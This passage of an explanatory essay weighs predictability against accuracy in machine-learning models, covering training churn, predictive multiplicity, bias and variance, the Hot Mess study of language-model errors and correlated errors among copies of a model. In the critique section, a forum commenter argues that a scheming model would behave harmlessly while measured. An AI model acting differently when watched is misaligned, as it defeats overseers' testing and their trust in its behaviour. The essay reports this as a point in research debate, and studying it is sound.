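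Penalties on the sum of the absolute prices don't always achieve this. If the receipt shows 1 kilo of each fruit, the price pairs (5, 0), (4, 1) and (2.5, 2.5) all have the same sum, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them. *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization, and automated model discovery* (2023) describes the same trade-off in larger problems. Penalties that raise each weight to a power above 1 make one set of weights dominant, which the paper calls predictability. Powers of 1 or below set many weights to zero, which makes the model easier to interpret. Larger penalties strengthen either effect but increase bias.

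Deep networks are less predictable. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that two models trained on the same data can disagree if training is random and the class of models isn't convex, meaning that a blend of two models may fall outside the class. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured this disagreement, which they call churn, by training a network on CIFAR-10 five times. Each run got about 91.7% of the test pictures right, but any two runs disagreed on about 8% of them. Using the same starting weights reduced churn to 5.7%. Fixing the order of the pictures as well reduced it to zero on ordinary processors, but only to 3.7% on graphics processors, whose arithmetic can vary slightly between runs.

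Making every run identical cut churn to zero but left accuracy at about 91.8%. An engineer can do this without adding any preference for simplicity.

The choice of run can matter a great deal to one person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examines data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A competing model with accuracy within 1% of the best model's gave a different prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competing model disagreed with the best model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports at least one such disagreement for up to about 50% of cases in its experiments.

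Smaller networks don't necessarily give more consistent predictions from one training run to the next. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on medical images, with 50 runs for each combination of network and data set. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of cases on which at least two runs disagreed ranged from 1.2% for a set of blood-cell images to 50% for a set of breast ultrasounds.

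When the researchers replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million, accuracy on the ultrasounds rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of cases on which all runs agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Eye scans showed a similar pattern. On the other three data sets, accuracy and agreement barely changed.

This is partly because two networks that are both right must agree. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two well-calibrated networks should disagree about as often as each is wrong. The CIFAR-10 networks fit this well, with an error rate of 8.3% and churn of 8.0%. Lockfisch and colleagues also cite work by Black and colleagues in which flexible neural networks disagreed more than simple linear models, so the effect of simplicity probably depends on how much it reduces accuracy. Comparing network sizes doesn't establish what a complexity penalty would do.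 Mingard and colleagues' small networks, for example, learned many different functions despite their strong simplicity bias.

### Steady and wrong

If a fraction p of retrained networks output yes for a case, two picked at random give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the answers when yes counts as 1 and no as 0. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) uses a relation of this kind to study networks trained with noise added to protect personal data. Variance measures how much the answers differ from one another, so it can be zero when every answer is wrong.

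Suppose the right dose for a patient is 1 millilitre, and a hospital retrains its pump controller many times. The bias is the difference between the average dose and the right one. Each dose is off by the bias plus its own deviation from the average. Since the deviations average zero, squaring and averaging gives

average squared error = bias² + variance.

The table follows three invented controllers. Its last two columns assume that the doses follow a bell curve.

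| | Average dose (ml) | Bias² + variance | Doses above 1.3 ml | Doses above 2 ml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | 37% | 0.4% |
| Penalty cuts variance | 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 | 16% | almost none |
| Penalty also raises bias | 1.4 | 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 | 84% | almost none |

With a bias of 0.2, cutting the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 reduces the error by more than half. If the penalty also raises the bias to 0.4, the controller is just as steady, but its error is larger than with no penalty. Compared with the unpenalised controller, it is safer for a patient who can tolerate up to 2 millilitres but much more dangerous for one who can tolerate only 1.3.

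Averaging can also reduce variance. The mean of nine independently trained controllers, each with a variance of 0.09, has a variance of 0.01 and still has a bias of 0.2. Its error is therefore 0.05, the same as with the successful penalty, but running nine controllers takes more computation, and the method works only if their deviations are independent.

### Random errors and systematic ones

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the same division to study how language models fail. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Errors would count as bias if a model consistently pursued the wrong goal, and as variance if it did something different each time. They defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. Unlike the researchers who studied churn, they kept each model fixed and usually asked it the same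 question at least 30 times.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all available by summer 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also split the answers to each question into shorter and longer groups. The longer answers were less consistent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

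Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the transformers got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged and did not change the bias, but averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

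Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they make an exception for cases where developers specify the training goal badly. In those cases, they expect the resulting bias to make up most of the remaining error as models improve, because the other errors shrink.

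If a model passes a pass-or-fail task at a rate of p, its total squared error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is p. A model that passes 99 times in 100 therefore scores 99% for incoherence, even if it always fails in the same way. The researchers scored each test of a software repair this way, but used a measure based on KL divergence for most multiple-choice questions.

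RobertM objects in the forum post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as very incoherent even though it would hardly ever go wrong. He also argues that the effect of model size is mostly neutral or the reverse of what the abstract emphasises, and that a scheming model would look harmless while anyone was measuring it. One author replied that some of the writing did overstate what the results imply for alignment and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and the team revised its blog post. Another author defended the paper's approach, arguing that trends measured across model sizes are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments.

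*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the finding about length. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more answers than a short one, so the inconsistency may come from the questions rather than the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that an inconsistent agent may have lost track of an instruction, failed to look for a danger, or weighed its values badly. Its author proposes repeating the instruction just before the agent acts, to see which failures disappear, but hasn't run the test.

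The link between length and inconsistency looks solid for these models, but it is weak grounds for a forecast about much more capable ones. The study also didn't vary any complexity penalty. It suggests at most that shorter procedures produce more consistent errors, and doesn't show that they produce fewer.

### Failures that people can find and block

The best argument for consistent systems is that their faults are easier to deal with. If a pump gives an overdose every time a nurse enters a certain weight, one test with that weight reveals the fault. If it does so only 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 tests with that weight for a 95% chance of seeing the fault once, and about 300 more after a repair to be fairly confident that it worked. A consistent fault is also easier to block, because one line of code can reject the weight that triggers it.

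This assumes that somebody tests the right weight. A fault that depends on an untested input will not show up in three hundred repetitions of the wrong test, and testers cannot tell from the system's steady behaviour that such an input exists.

Disagreement between networks can serve as a warning that a case may be misjudged. Lockfisch and colleagues propose running several networks and passing a case to a doctor when too few of them agree. In their experiments, the networks were more often wrong on cases where they disagreed, so this catches many errors. It can't catch a case that every network gets wrong in the same way. Some of these shared errors became visible with larger networks, which began to disagree about them. A penalty that made all the networks agree without correcting them would remove the warning.

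### When an opponent can make the same forecast

Being predictable is a weakness against an opponent. In the game of matching pennies, Ana and Ben each show heads or tails. Ana wins a point from Ben if the coins match, and he wins one from her if they don't. If Ben follows a fixed rule and Ana works it out, she wins every round. His only safe plan is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, which gives both players an average score of zero.

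Suppose Ben must use a machine of the kind that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but can draw it at random before the game. A one-state machine shows heads for ever or tails for ever, so Ana can use a two-state machine to copy his last move and win every round after the first. If Ben's machine has two states, there are 64 possibilities. Ana can list them all, rule out those that don't fit his moves so far, and follow the majority vote of the rest, as with the programs in Solomonoff's method. She then makes at most six mistakes. With ten states, the list has about 10²³ entries. She would make at most 76 mistakes, but she would need an enormous machine to keep track of the list.

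Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows how much larger Ana's machine can be without giving her an advantage. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the repeated game approaches that of a single round as both machines grow, even if one machine's size is a polynomial in the other's, such as n² states against n. A player with a large enough machine is therefore almost as safe as one who can choose moves at random. The theorem describes the limit, so it doesn't give the number of states Ben needs. But a strong penalty on states would push him back towards the one-state machines that Ana can beat with a two-state machine.

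A rule that uses randomness can be very short. If an inspector rolls a die each morning to decide whether to visit a factory, the owner can forecast how often she comes but not on which days. A commenter on RobertM's post notes that such behaviour, however well it works, would count as incoherent under Hägele and colleagues' measure.

For AI systems, the effect of simplification depends on what it removes. Chang and colleagues' image networks became easier to fool when they had a stronger simplicity bias, but Eysenbach and colleagues' robots became harder to disturb, probably because an attacker gains little by altering observations that a robot mostly ignores.

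### When every copy fails at once

Suppose ten hospitals each use a controller that fails on 5% of days. If the controllers are identical and face the same conditions, all ten fail together on 5% of days. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. In both cases, an average of 0.5 controllers fail per day.

The independent controllers also have a disadvantage, because at least one of them fails on 40% of days, compared with 5% for the identical ones. Hospitals should prefer identical controllers if a single failure anywhere would be a catastrophe, and independent ones if they can send patients to one another when a controller fails. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes an economic version of this problem from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker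 separately but can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements.

Copies of one language model are far from independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model, over 50 forecasting questions. With N agents and a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

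N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which gives about 1.4 for ten agents. Runs in which all ten got a question right or all ten got it wrong were much more common than independence would predict. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for a single agent, a gap well within the margin of error.

Buying models from different companies may not prevent correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar human-feedback training and architectures as causes. Some answers may also have leaked into the training data.

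These correlations overstate how far the models share a flaw. If two perfect forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are perfectly correlated, because they miss by the same amount on every toss. A better measure would compare the models' errors with those of good human forecasters on the same questions. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of simplicity, though a shared reliance on the simplest feature, as in Shah and colleagues' networks, could contribute to the correlations.

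### When a forecast prevents harm

How much predictability reduces harm depends on how many failures people stop. Suppose one controller gives a wrong dose in 1% of cases, at random, and nobody can tell which. A simpler controller gives a wrong dose in 2% of cases, all involving small children. When the errors are equally severe, the simpler controller does less harm only if staff who know the pattern correct more than half of its wrong doses. In general, if the more predictable system fails at a rate s and the less predictable one at a lower rate u, people must block a fraction greater than 1 − u/s of the more predictable system's failures for it to do less harm. If the more predictable system doesn't fail more often, it does less harm whenever people block any of its failures.

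Several things can keep that share low. The hospital may never have tested the controller on small children. The nurse may know the rule but lack the time to intervene or the authority to override the pump. And if somebody can profit from the failure, as with a fraud detector that ignores payments below a certain amount, criminals may learn the rule before the bank fixes the detector.

When many copies of a system are installed, the timing also affects how much harm a fault does. If ten hospitals install the same controller a month apart, the others can learn of a fault from an overdose at one, but if all ten install it on the same night, patients at every hospital may be overdosed before the hospitals can warn each other.
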